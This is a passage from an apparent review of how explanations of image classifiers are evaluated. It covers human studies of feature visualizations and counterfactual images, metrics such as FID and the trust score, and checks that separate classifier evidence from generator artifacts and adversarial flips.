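| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Difference in d′ | 0.99 | 1.06 |

By share of the possible gain, the two networks are nearly tied, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead. ViT-B/32's 3.4-point lead after subtraction is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, assuming independent answers and about 2,500 of them per network in the original study. The safest conclusion is that the task doesn't distinguish these two networks. The control experiment still matters because it shows that a raw score of 80% can mean different things for different networks.

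The same shortcut may have affected the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. Their participants scored close to 50% without references, but that condition also removed the least exciting images, which make elimination possible. When participants saw a single strongly exciting image and no unexciting ones, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 64% with a visualization. This 9-point gap is about half the 19-point gap in the full version of the same experiment. Elimination is probably easier when the unexciting references are photographs too, so it could account for some of the difference between the two gaps, although the full version also had more images of both kinds.

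The task with covered squares doesn't have this problem, because it has no unexciting references and participants in its baseline see everything except the visualization. Its gain of 8 points is therefore a cleaner estimate of what a visualization adds, though it comes from one network and a small number of units.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that offer no wrong answer to eliminate. They also stopped testing single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Instead, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This second network expresses the first one's activity as a combination of a few directions, which they call features, from a large learned collection. Each feature is meant to stand for one thing.

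For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification. Participants learned about each feature from a synthetic visualization, nine photographs that strongly excite it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responds. MACO, the method that produced the visualizations, holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its level in a typical photograph and optimizes only how the frequencies line up.

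In the pointing task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to respond. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap of that photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the value at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[8pt] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

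Suppose 80% of the pixels are below the mean, as in a heatmap with one small hot spot. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75, and a click at the 40th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level because a click on an area of average heat gets that score.

However, random clicks wouldn't average 0.5. Their expected score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.35 for this heatmap and 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the mean. The guessing level therefore still varies between networks. It is lower for features with small hot spots, but people scored higher on those features in the study, so the variation doesn't explain the results. Real participants don't click at random, and many would probably click on the main object if they had no better idea. The researchers could measure this by giving people uninformative references, as they did for the older task, but they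 don't report doing so for clicks.

In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's plausibility is its average CLIP similarity to the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responds most. This score averages 0.19 when descriptions are paired with images from other features. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by a language model that compares sentences.

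Plausibility compares the words with the photographs, not with the feature, so "dog's ear" scores well if the photographs show ears, even if the feature responds to the texture of the fur. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility can't directly establish whether a description is right. Repeating the calculation with six other models in place of CLIP didn't change which of the five equally large networks scored best and worst, but all six would share this weakness.

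The study compared two networks trained on labelled images (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B) with four foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and can be used for many tasks. The analysis included 13,400 answers from 377 people, and the table gives the median for each network.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing (× 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
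| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The pointing result depends partly on the heatmap method. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

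A network's performance at classifying or segmenting images was not significantly related to any of these scores. Features that responded in small, confined areas were easier for people to point at and describe, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the six networks. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks are very few for conclusions like these.

Every participant saw the visualization, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the study compares networks but doesn't show whether the synthetic image helped anyone. The test images from the 2021 experiment suggest that photographs alone might have helped as much. Repeating the pointing task without the MACO image would show whether that is true.

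### Confidence can mislead

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. SigLIP had the lowest confidence and also did badly. Colin and colleagues conclude that a network can feel more interpretable than it is. They report correlations of 0.34 between confidence and plausibility and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. The medians in the table give lower correlations, so the reported ones were probably calculated across individual features. If so, confidence weakly indicates whether someone has understood a particular feature, but it isn't a sound way to rank networks.

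Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, where people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with visualizations. Those experiments used the same network throughout and changed only the reference images. A different network has different features to understand, and clear photographs of birds, for example, may make people confident in a description that misses what the feature responds to.

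Asking people whether visualizations seem intuitive works no better. When Borowski and colleagues also asked this, ratings varied widely between participants and were neutral on average. Yet in the first experiment, the same people predicted the channel's response correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references.

### How VITAL was tested

VITAL is newer than any method in the prediction experiments. It generates images by matching the network's internal activity to its activity on real reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues compared it with MACO, DeepInversion, and an older method they call Fourier, which is based on the work of Olah and colleagues. The table gives their results for images generated from ResNet50 to represent ImageNet labels. The middle columns show how often ResNet50 itself gave the images their intended labels, and the FID in ResNet50's features.

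| Images | Correct label from ResNet50 | FID | Correct label from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, 224 pixels wide | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO, 224 pixels wide | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| MACO, 1,024 pixels wide | 2.1% | 495 | 1.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL, 5 reference photographs | 99.5% | 40 | 57.6% |
| VITAL, 50 reference photographs | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| VITAL, 20 unrelated photographs added | 99.9% | 113 | 47.3% |
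| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

ResNet50's own accuracy is nearly useless for comparing the better methods. When the researchers mixed photographs from other classes into VITAL's reference images, CLIP recognized far fewer of the generated images, but ResNet50 still labelled nearly all of them correctly.

FID depends heavily on which network's features are used to compute it. DeepInversion's narrow lead over VITAL for DenseNet121 came from DenseNet121's own features, although the paper's main text attributes it to ResNet50's. The supplement lists the two separately, and with ResNet50's features VITAL has the better score, 79 to 93. The finding that the less recognizable images had the better FID is therefore secure only for ResNet50.

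Görgün and colleagues also compared visualizations of 90 units inside ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The AUC was 0.26 for MACO and 0.31 for Fourier, so their synthetic images activated the unit more strongly than a photograph from this set only about a quarter to a third of the time. VITAL reached 0.56. It is odd that MACO and Fourier images, which are optimized to activate a unit, usually did so less than the photographs, and this may be one reason photographs make such good references.

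In the main user study, 58 volunteers did three tasks. They rated from 1 to 5 how well images fit a given word, and then how well VITAL and MACO images of inner units matched photographs that activate those units. Finally, they described an image in their own words without knowing its class, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL did best on all three tasks, and its median similarity in the last task was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

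The last task is the most convincing, because the answer is hidden and people can get it wrong. As Görgün and colleagues point out, the word in the first task reveals what the image should show. Matching images to photographs is also a rather easy test for a method that uses such photographs as its target. None of the three tasks required people to predict what the network would do.

A smaller study with 42 people did, using the covered-square task from 2021:

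| Images | Class units: correct | Class units: confidence (1–3) | Inner units: correct | Inner units: confidence (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | not available | not available |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |

These scores are much higher than the 68% in the original experiment, even for Fourier, which is based on the same method. The units, the photographs or the placement of the squares must have made the task easier, and people might have scored 80% or more without any visualization. The study didn't test people without visualizations, or with photographs in their place, so it can't show how much any of the methods helped.

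The differences between methods are also small. For class units, the percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would put VITAL three correct answers ahead of MACO (p = 0.24). For inner units, they are consistent with 126 answers per method, with 6 errors for VITAL and 14 for MACO. The inner-unit result is stronger evidence of a difference, but it is still not conclusive.

### Do more realistic images help more?

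In the early results, people predicted best with photographs, but this may not be because photographs are more realistic than visualizations. Photographs also differ from visualizations in what they contain, and they resemble the photographs in the test. When the task was to predict the effect of covering part of an image, neither ordinary photographs nor mostly blurred ones were better than visualizations.

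In the VITAL comparison, FID separates the better methods from the worse ones but ranks the top two in the wrong order. DeepInversion and VITAL have far better FIDs than MACO and Fourier, and people also did better with them. But DeepInversion has the best FID for ResNet50, even though people described VITAL's images more accurately. Within VITAL, going from 5 reference photographs to 50 worsened FID from 40 to 59 but raised CLIP's recognition rate from 58% to 67%, so tuning the method by FID would have favored the less recognizable images.

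In the supplement, Görgün and colleagues say they found MACO's images more readable at 1,024 pixels wide than at 224, but that this seemed subjective and the automated scores did not reflect it. All three scores were worse for the larger images, and ResNet50's accuracy fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. The scores may be misleading, because resizing the large images for the networks could destroy the detail that makes them readable. Or the researchers may have had the same experience as the participants who felt sure about DINOv2. They could find out by asking people to name the images at both sizes without telling them the class.

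No experiment here varied the realism of a visualization while keeping the unit and the rest of the task the same. A new experiment could make several versions of each visualization, then have one group rate how natural they look and another use them to predict the unit's response. Adding groups that see photographs or no references would also show whether the best visualization is worth using instead of nine photographs, which take almost no effort to find.

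## Testing whether counterfactual images convey the right change

A visual counterfactual shows a change, so a viewer has to recognize what changed and in which direction. Real-or-fake tests don't measure whether viewers recognize this. Researchers can ask viewers to label the altered image, ask experts which features appeared or disappeared, or ask people to make the change themselves and compare their version with the machine's.

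### Labelling the altered image

In a blind-labelling test, viewers see only the altered image and choose a label from a fixed list, without knowing the original or target label. If a method has turned smiling faces into serious ones, most viewers should answer "serious".

A separate group of viewers should label the original images, because some may have been ambiguous before editing. If viewers call 20% of the originals and 65% of the altered images "serious", the edits account for only 45 of the 65 percentage points. Viewers should also label real photographs of serious faces, to show how high the score can go. If they label only 75% of those correctly, 65% is a good result for the altered images.

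A high score shows that people can see the change and read it as the target class, but it doesn't show which part of the image they relied on. If the method made the face look older as well as serious, viewers would still choose the right label but might miss that the change in age is also part of the explanation.

A low score is harder to interpret. Viewers may keep the original label because the change is invisible or unfinished, but they would also keep it if the method had correctly exposed a flawed classifier. For example, every viewer would still call the sitter in the earlier portrait blond after the method added a beard, and that disagreement with the classifier reveals its shortcut. Blind labelling therefore works best when the classifier's reasons ought to match people's, as in grading a disease. Showing viewers both versions in random order and asking what differs is a better way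 to find a shortcut like the beard.

None of the studies below tried blind labelling with people. The closest precedent so far is the VITAL task in which people described an image without knowing its class. A later section covers a test in which ophthalmologists graded retinal counterfactuals.

### Marking features before and after

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, asked experts to name the changes. Their method, MoPaDi, explains classifiers that work on microscope images of stained tissue. An encoder summarizes a small square of tissue, called a tile, as a list of 512 numbers, $z$. The method moves this list in a direction $d$ that raises the classifier's score for the other class:

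$$\hat{z} = z + \alpha \cdot 512 \cdot d$$

A diffusion model then generates a new tile from $\hat{z}$ and a noise version of the original tile, which helps preserve the rest of the tissue. Raising $\alpha$ in steps produces a series of images that gradually change from one class towards the other.

Raters saw each series of four or five images in order. Using a checklist prepared for the task, they marked every feature present in the first image and every feature present in the last. Three board-certified pathologists rated all the series, and a trainee joined them for the colon task.

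| Classifier | Series | Main changes the raters marked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal colon lining or tumor | 30 | Towards tumor: abnormal nuclei and disorganized growth appeared, goblet-like cells disappeared |
| Colorectal tumor with or without high microsatellite instability, a genetic marker | 52 | Towards high instability: glands broke down, solid growth and mucus increased |
| Two types of lung cancer, squamous cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma | 32 | Towards adenocarcinoma: glands and mucus appeared, keratin and other squamous features decreased |

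The changes mostly match the features pathologists already associate with these classes, and the opposite edits generally produced the opposite changes. Seeing these changes is more informative than seeing only a label, because an expert can compare each feature with those the classifier should use. Some lung tiles kept squamous features even after the classifier's prediction changed to adenocarcinoma. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may prioritize other features, although the generator could also have failed to remove the squamous ones.

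But the test wasn't blind. Raters knew which image was the original, saw the steps in between, and worked from a list of features relevant to the task. A pathologist who recognized the two classes could have filled in much of the checklist from general knowledge. Showing the first and last images separately, in random order, would reduce this problem. Adding checklist items for features that shouldn't change would also help.

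The published percentages can also overstate how common a feature is, because they count it as present if any one rater marked it. If each of three raters independently marked an absent feature 10% of the time, it would be counted as present in 27% of the images ($1 - 0.9^3$), and with four raters in 34%. The same rule applies to the originals, so a large difference between the original and counterfactual images is still evidence of a change. The paper also plots the agreement between raters for each feature, which readers should check before relying on a percentage.

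A checklist can miss changes that nobody thought to include. Many of the colorectal images also changed colour, so the researchers made hybrids that combined the tissue structure of one version with the staining of the other. For edits towards high instability, the classifier's raw score rose by a median of 8.9. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 and staining 1.1. Structure seems to matter much more than staining, although the software can't separate the two perfectly.

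The researchers also gave the colorectal images to three other classifiers, and the predictions of all three moved towards the intended class. This check resembles blind labelling, with classifiers in place of people, but the three were trained on the same slides as the classifier under study, so they may rely on the same shortcuts.

FID is little help here in judging whether the edits were readable. The paper reports it for newly generated tiles, not for the counterfactuals. The model used for the colon task had by far the worst FID, 36.95, which the researchers attribute to the variety of tissue in that dataset, but raters still recognized the expected changes.

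### Comparing the machine's edits with people's own

Checklists and labels start from the machine's image, but in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) had people make the changes themselves. The team trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on doodles of five objects, then selected 50 digits and 30 doodles that the classifiers had mislabeled. Participants were told the wrong and right labels for each image, then drew or erased parts of it to help the program label it correctly.

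The digit experiment had 42 participants, all computer science students. Half could make any changes they liked, and the other half had to make the smallest changes possible. Only five people edited the doodles in a pilot.

Four automated methods edited the same images. The simplest, Min-Edit, looks for the image $I'$ that minimizes

$$\left(b_t(I') - p_t\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert I - I' \rVert_1$$

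The first term pushes the classifier's probability for the target label, $b_t(I')$, towards a chosen value $p_t$. The second sums the pixel differences between $I'$ and the original image $I$, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. CEM-PN and VLK are also designed to keep $I'$ similar to the training images, while Revise searches for $I'$ in a generator's latent space.

People changed the digits significantly more than the automated methods Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. When asked for the smallest possible changes, people made smaller edits, but these were still larger than those methods' edits. Another method, Revise, made larger changes than people by one measure of pixel distance and about the same by another.

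People and the automated methods also changed different things. When the classifier misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the automated methods changed a few pixels almost invisibly or, in the case of Revise, found no counterfactual. People's edits were also closer to typical examples of the correct class, based on a measure of how similarly the classifier represents two images.

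| Edited by | Classifier's confidence, digits | Classifier's confidence, doodles | Fit with other images, digits | Fit with other images, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The confidence columns give the classifier's average probability for the correct label while parts of the network are randomly switched off. People did far better on this measure. The last two columns give 10-LOF, which compares how densely packed the data are around an image and around its neighbours. Higher is better, and Revise scored much higher than people, even though its images got the lowest confidence. A researcher could make either people's images or Revise's look more plausible by choosing the metric.

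Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human edits of an image before measuring them. Averaging can't explain why the human edits were larger, and if anything it understates the difference, because the distance from the original to an average image is never more than the average distance to the individual images. But averaging smooths out individual quirks, which may have made the human versions look more typical of their class than any one person's drawing.

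The paper concludes that people prefer counterfactuals closer to typical examples. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because nobody rated the machine's images or chose between the two kinds. Participants also couldn't see where the classifier's boundary lay, so they couldn't find the smallest edit that would cross it and could only draw something that looked clearly right to them.

People's edits are therefore a good reference for meaningfulness but a poor one for faithfulness. People look for rotor blades in a helicopter, but the classifier may have failed because of a line's thickness. If evaluators rewarded methods for resembling human edits, they would favour images that hide such a flaw.

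### Whether standard metrics predict what people think

Papers on counterfactuals usually report metrics such as the size of the change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, published in March 2026, tested seven of these metrics against the ratings of 167 people. The explanations were tables rather than images, and they showed which entries would have to change for a model to give a different answer about a mushroom, a person's obesity level or a patient's heart disease.

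Each of the 85 explanations received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. These judgements largely rose and fell together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 74% of their variation, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score. Domnich and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ratings of written scenarios.

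Two of the metrics measured the size of the change, by counting the altered entries and by adding up the differences. The others measured distance from the training data, how unrelated the altered entries were to each other, whether a second model agreed with the new answer, and how many of the model's most important inputs had changed. The seventh, the trust score, is

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

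where $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the distance from the altered case to the nearest training examples of its new class, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those of the closest other class. FID was not among the metrics, and neither was any other image score, so the study provides no direct evidence about FID.

Across all the explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.31, p = 0.004), accounting for about 9% of the variation. The other six scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

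Combining the datasets obscures opposite patterns in two of them. For mushrooms, larger and more varied changes went with lower ratings, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, more varied changes and changes to more of the important inputs went with higher ratings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. A metric that correlates positively with ratings in one dataset and negatively in another can look unrelated to quality when researchers combine the two. Some of the individual results may also be luck, since the researchers tested 126 correlations within the three datasets and would expect about six to be significant by chance.

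Even the direction of the correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a low number is a good rating. The paper treats positive correlations as approval but doesn't report reversing the scale. The printed averages look unreversed, because understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, and would be the worst-rated quality if the scale had been reversed. If the correlations used the same numbers, the positive ones mean that explanations with higher trust scores tended to get worse ratings. Either way, the correlations are weak and inconsistent between datasets.

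Combining metrics didn't help either. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model. On average, every kind with a reported result predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the mean rating did. In the paper's most closely examined example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and accounted for 33% of the variation, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse. But each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, very few for fitting a prediction model, so this is weak evidence that the metrics have nothing useful to add.

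The study provides stronger evidence against a close match between these metrics and lay opinion than against a modest one. Within each dataset, it was likely to detect a correlation only if the true value was about 0.5 or more. Even with all 85 explanations, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value of 0.3. All the explanations came from one method. The raters were members of the public, and experts might answer differently.

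*Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues) compared five counterfactual methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. It used no human raters, but it checked whether plausibility metrics agreed with each other. One metric, IM1, compares how well a network trained on the target class can reconstruct the image with how well a network trained on the original class can. Another measures the image's distance from real images of the target class. On digits, the correlation between these two metrics was 0.014. With a correlation that low, they can't both correlate above about 0.71 with the same human ratings, so at least one must be an imperfect substitute for asking people.

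The researchers propose another metric, Moran's I, which measures how similar neighbouring pixels are and can detect checkerboard patterns. Its correlation with the distance metric on digits was only 0.26. VLK, which the study calls alibi-Proto-CF, had the best IM1 and the worst Moran's I on both kinds of image. The people who developed VLK also proposed IM1, which makes its good IM1 score less impressive.

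Earlier comparisons often chose a single target class for each image, and this choice can change the result. One method, PIECE, reached the requested digit in 27% of attempts, but it reached at least one of the nine possible targets for 79% of the images. It succeeded in 57% of attempts to turn a 4 into a 9, but in only 9% of attempts to turn a 7 into a 6. A human study that used only easy pairs would make the method look much better than it is. Kareem and colleagues plan a user study to test which metrics match human judgments.

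### Language models in place of raters

Language models might be able to predict people's ratings even if formulas can't. Domnich and colleagues tested this with the ratings of their written scenarios. They sorted the average ratings on each scale into low, medium and high, and asked language models to predict the category. Without extra training, the best model was right 63% of the time. After training on part of the ratings, the best models reached 85%.

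The 85% accuracy is inflated because the same scenarios appeared in both training and testing, only with different scales. Since most of the scales correlate, a model trained on a scenario's high feasibility ratings could probably predict that its satisfaction ratings were high too. On six scenarios excluded from training, the best accuracy was 81%.

Six scenarios are very few, and accuracy varied greatly by scale. It was 88% for satisfaction but 50% for trust, defined as the belief that the suggested change would work. Accuracy for understandability was 100%, but average ratings on that scale ran only from 3.9 to 5.6 out of 6, so no scenario belonged in the low category. The 33% baseline for random guessing is therefore too easy to beat. A better baseline would always choose the most common category on each scale.

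The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. But the experiment had models read text, while rating counterfactual images would require a model to detect a small visual change and interpret it. The researchers also warn that developers could adjust explanations to get higher ratings from the model without making them more useful. They recommend using language models to supplement human raters, which seems right. Even a model that matched human ratings perfectly would only reproduce people's opinions of an explanation.

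### Rating an explanation highly and using it correctly

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave an answer, which was wrong a quarter of the time, and explained it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognized or four similar meals.

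People trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when shown the similar meals. If the researchers had asked only about preference, they would have recommended the explanation that made errors harder to notice.

In another version, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. This time, they preferred and trusted the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making their own decision.

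This also challenges the prediction tests in the previous section, but how seriously depends on who will use the explanation. A doctor choosing a treatment doesn't need to predict the classifier, so a study should measure the quality of the doctor's decisions. An engineer auditing the classifier does need to know how it will respond to new images, so prediction is a realistic test. Neither benefits from an explanation that is satisfying but doesn't help with these tasks.

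An attractive explanation can do harm. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones. Delaney and colleagues describe a study in which people followed an app's insulin advice even when it was wrong, and counterfactuals didn't improve their knowledge.

There is little good evidence that counterfactual images improve people's performance. Delaney and colleagues review an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which people were right 77.8% of the time with highlighted counterfactual regions, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation. The experiment had only 26 participants, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Cai and colleagues studied 1,150 people, using doodles that a classifier had misidentified. People rated their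 understanding of the system higher after seeing other doodles of the intended object, but not after seeing similar doodles of different objects, which are a simple form of counterfactual.

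## Checking that a realistic image reports the model and not the generator

A counterfactual can show a clear change and still misrepresent the classifier, because two models produce it. The classifier supplies a direction, and the generator turns any direction into a natural-looking picture. Viewers cannot tell which model a detail came from, and realism scores do not show it either, as with the branch behind the beak in the first section.

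### Where the content comes from

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that explaining a classifier with a generative model means explaining one black box with another. Suppose a GAN adds a bright patch to a brain scan and the label flips to "tumor". The patch may be there because the classifier relies on such patches, because the generator draws them in most tumor scans, or as a by-product of the search. For an audit, Kelly and colleagues prefer an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if a more realistic one exists.

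Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the problem for feature visualization in mathematical form. Their method draws images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the generator gives to image $x$, $s(x)$ is the unit's response, and $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance. Of all distributions with the same average response, this one stays closest to the generator's own.

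The formula also shows why stronger guidance can't remove everything the generator adds. For any two images $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\, e^{\beta\,(s(A)-s(B))}$$

Let $A$ be an image of a whole bird on a branch and $B$ an image of an isolated beak, and suppose the beak unit responds equally to both. The last factor is then 1 at any strength, so if the generator makes $A$ nine times as probable as $B$, the method will produce $A$ nine times as often as $B$.

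Methods without a generator have a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues show that a penalty on unwanted image properties, such as differences between neighbouring pixels, works as a hidden assumption about what images look like. Some of the smoothness in the result therefore comes from the penalty rather than the model.

A strong response from the unit doesn't establish that an image reflects the model rather than the generator. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided their generator with both a feature's activation and a CLIP score for how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. Across four pictures, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content changed substantially. The prompt was supplying much of the picture, which could not be seen from the activation alone. *GRAIL* (2026), which deals with time series,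 warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while weakening the contrast that makes the measurement meaningful.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favoring natural images may also cause the generator to leave out evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural.

### What happens without a generator

The usual argument for using a generator is that people can't interpret images made without one. Zhou and colleagues showed four people sets of four images for each of 100 features, and asked how clearly each set shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO, which has no generator. The raters differed a lot. One gave the two methods averages of 2.90 and 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The study also didn't check whether the shared concept was the one the feature responds to, so four pictures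 that all contain a branch could score highly even if the feature responds to something else.

A counterfactual image may be an adversarial example. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) shows a handwritten 9 for which several methods produced images that the classifier assigned to the target class with very high probability. One image was almost indistinguishable from the original, another looked like an adversarial example, and the one from REVISE looked far more plausible. But REVISE relies on a second model, so its image isn't necessarily more faithful to the classifier.

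Kelly and colleagues try to avoid using a generator. Their method starts from a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels diseased. A tool called ReX covers parts of the diseased scan to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" label. The method then marks a rectangle on the healthy scan and moves the pixel values inside it towards the values in that set. If the label doesn't flip, the method uses a larger rectangle.

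The better version of this method flipped the model's prediction for 85% of 560 brain MRI images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the original, and for 67% of 277 skin lesion images within 0.48. A GAN and the diffusion method MoPaDi generally needed larger changes, although both flipped more of the skin images when the limit was looser.

The GAN's counterfactuals were also much more similar to each other than the original images were. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned to turn every image into nearly the same picture. They add that a shortcut in the classifier may also have contributed to the similarity.

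Kelly and colleagues count a flip within a distance limit as success, so an invisible adversarial change would easily pass their test. Their method also copies only the pixel values from the diseased scan, not their arrangement, and by default it takes the position from that scan too. A flip therefore shows that certain brightness values in that position are enough to change the classifier's output. This result can't be a generator's invention, but it is little evidence of which shapes or textures the classifier normally relies on. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

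### Flips that mean nothing

Using a generator doesn't rule out adversarial flips either. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, trained a generator to turn a classifier's internal features into images. When they rewarded the generator for staying close to the source image, it learned to flip the classifier's prediction with noise too faint to see. Zaher and colleagues also say earlier methods failed partly because their generators were powerful enough to produce natural-looking images that merely fool the classifier.

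Bender and colleagues include this problem in their criteria for a good counterfactual, which they adapt from work on expert systems by Swartout and Moore in 1993:

- *Fidelity* requires a strong response from the classifier as well as a plausible change, so a flip at one accidental dip in its score isn't enough.
- *Understandability* requires that few features change. The measure compares the largest change with the average of the others, using features such as 40 facial attributes.
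- *Sufficiency* requires enough different counterfactuals for each image to reveal the various things the classifier relies on.

To test fidelity, they train a second classifier to imitate the first, starting from different random weights. A flip that depends on a quirk of the first network's weights should fail on the second. The non-adversarial rate is

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{\text{images that flip both classifiers}}{\text{images that flip the first}}$$

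For example, suppose a method edits 200 portraits and flips the classifier's answer on 160, a flip rate of 80%. If a second classifier also changes its answer on 40 of those 160, the non-adversarial rate is 40/160, or 25%. The edits then changed both classifiers' answers on 20% of the original 200 portraits.

The final percentage matters because a method can get a high non-adversarial rate by flipping only a few easy images. In the table, the first number in each cell is the published non-adversarial rate, and the second is that rate multiplied by the flip rate. SCE is Bender and colleagues' method, and FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME. The last three datasets contain planted shortcuts, explained below.

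| Method | Smiling faces | Smiling faces with a tag | Grey squares | Tissue from two hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 98% / 97% | 56% / 19% | 100% / 3% | 29% / 16% |
| DiME | 91% / 91% | 12% / 11% | 28% / 9% | 45% / 41% |
| FastDiME | 78% / 78% | 15% / 9% | 37% / 9% | 60% / 47% |
| SCE | 93% / 75% | 100% / 94% | 96% / 96% | 100% / 53% |

ACE's perfect rate on the squares is almost meaningless, because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images. On the tissue images, SCE's lead over FastDiME shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 6, and on ordinary smiling faces SCE drops from second place to last. SCE also probably has an advantage throughout, because it searches for counterfactuals with a smoothed imitation of the classifier and the test uses another imitation of the same classifier.

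The same study gives the best evidence for keeping a generator, because it shows that the generator did more than make the pictures attractive. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE on the squares, the flip rate fell from 100% to 48.5% and the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%.

The main weakness of the non-adversarial rate is that the two classifiers can share a flaw. The second is trained on the first one's outputs, so it can learn to respond to the same faint pattern. If that pattern caused 30 of the 40 surviving flips in the example, the rate would still be 25%. A low rate can mislead too, because a second classifier that copies the first poorly will miss some genuine flips. An evaluator should first check how often the two agree on unaltered images.

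A second classifier trained independently on correct labels would share fewer of the model's flaws, but it could lead the evaluator to discard a correct explanation. A good independent classifier would still label the bearded sitter blond. An imitation of the model should reproduce the shortcut, so the evaluator would keep the explanation. If an image flips the imitation's prediction but not the independent classifier's, the cause may be a shortcut or a quirk that the imitation shares with the model, and the evaluator has to look for a visible change that explains the flip.

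### What robust networks add

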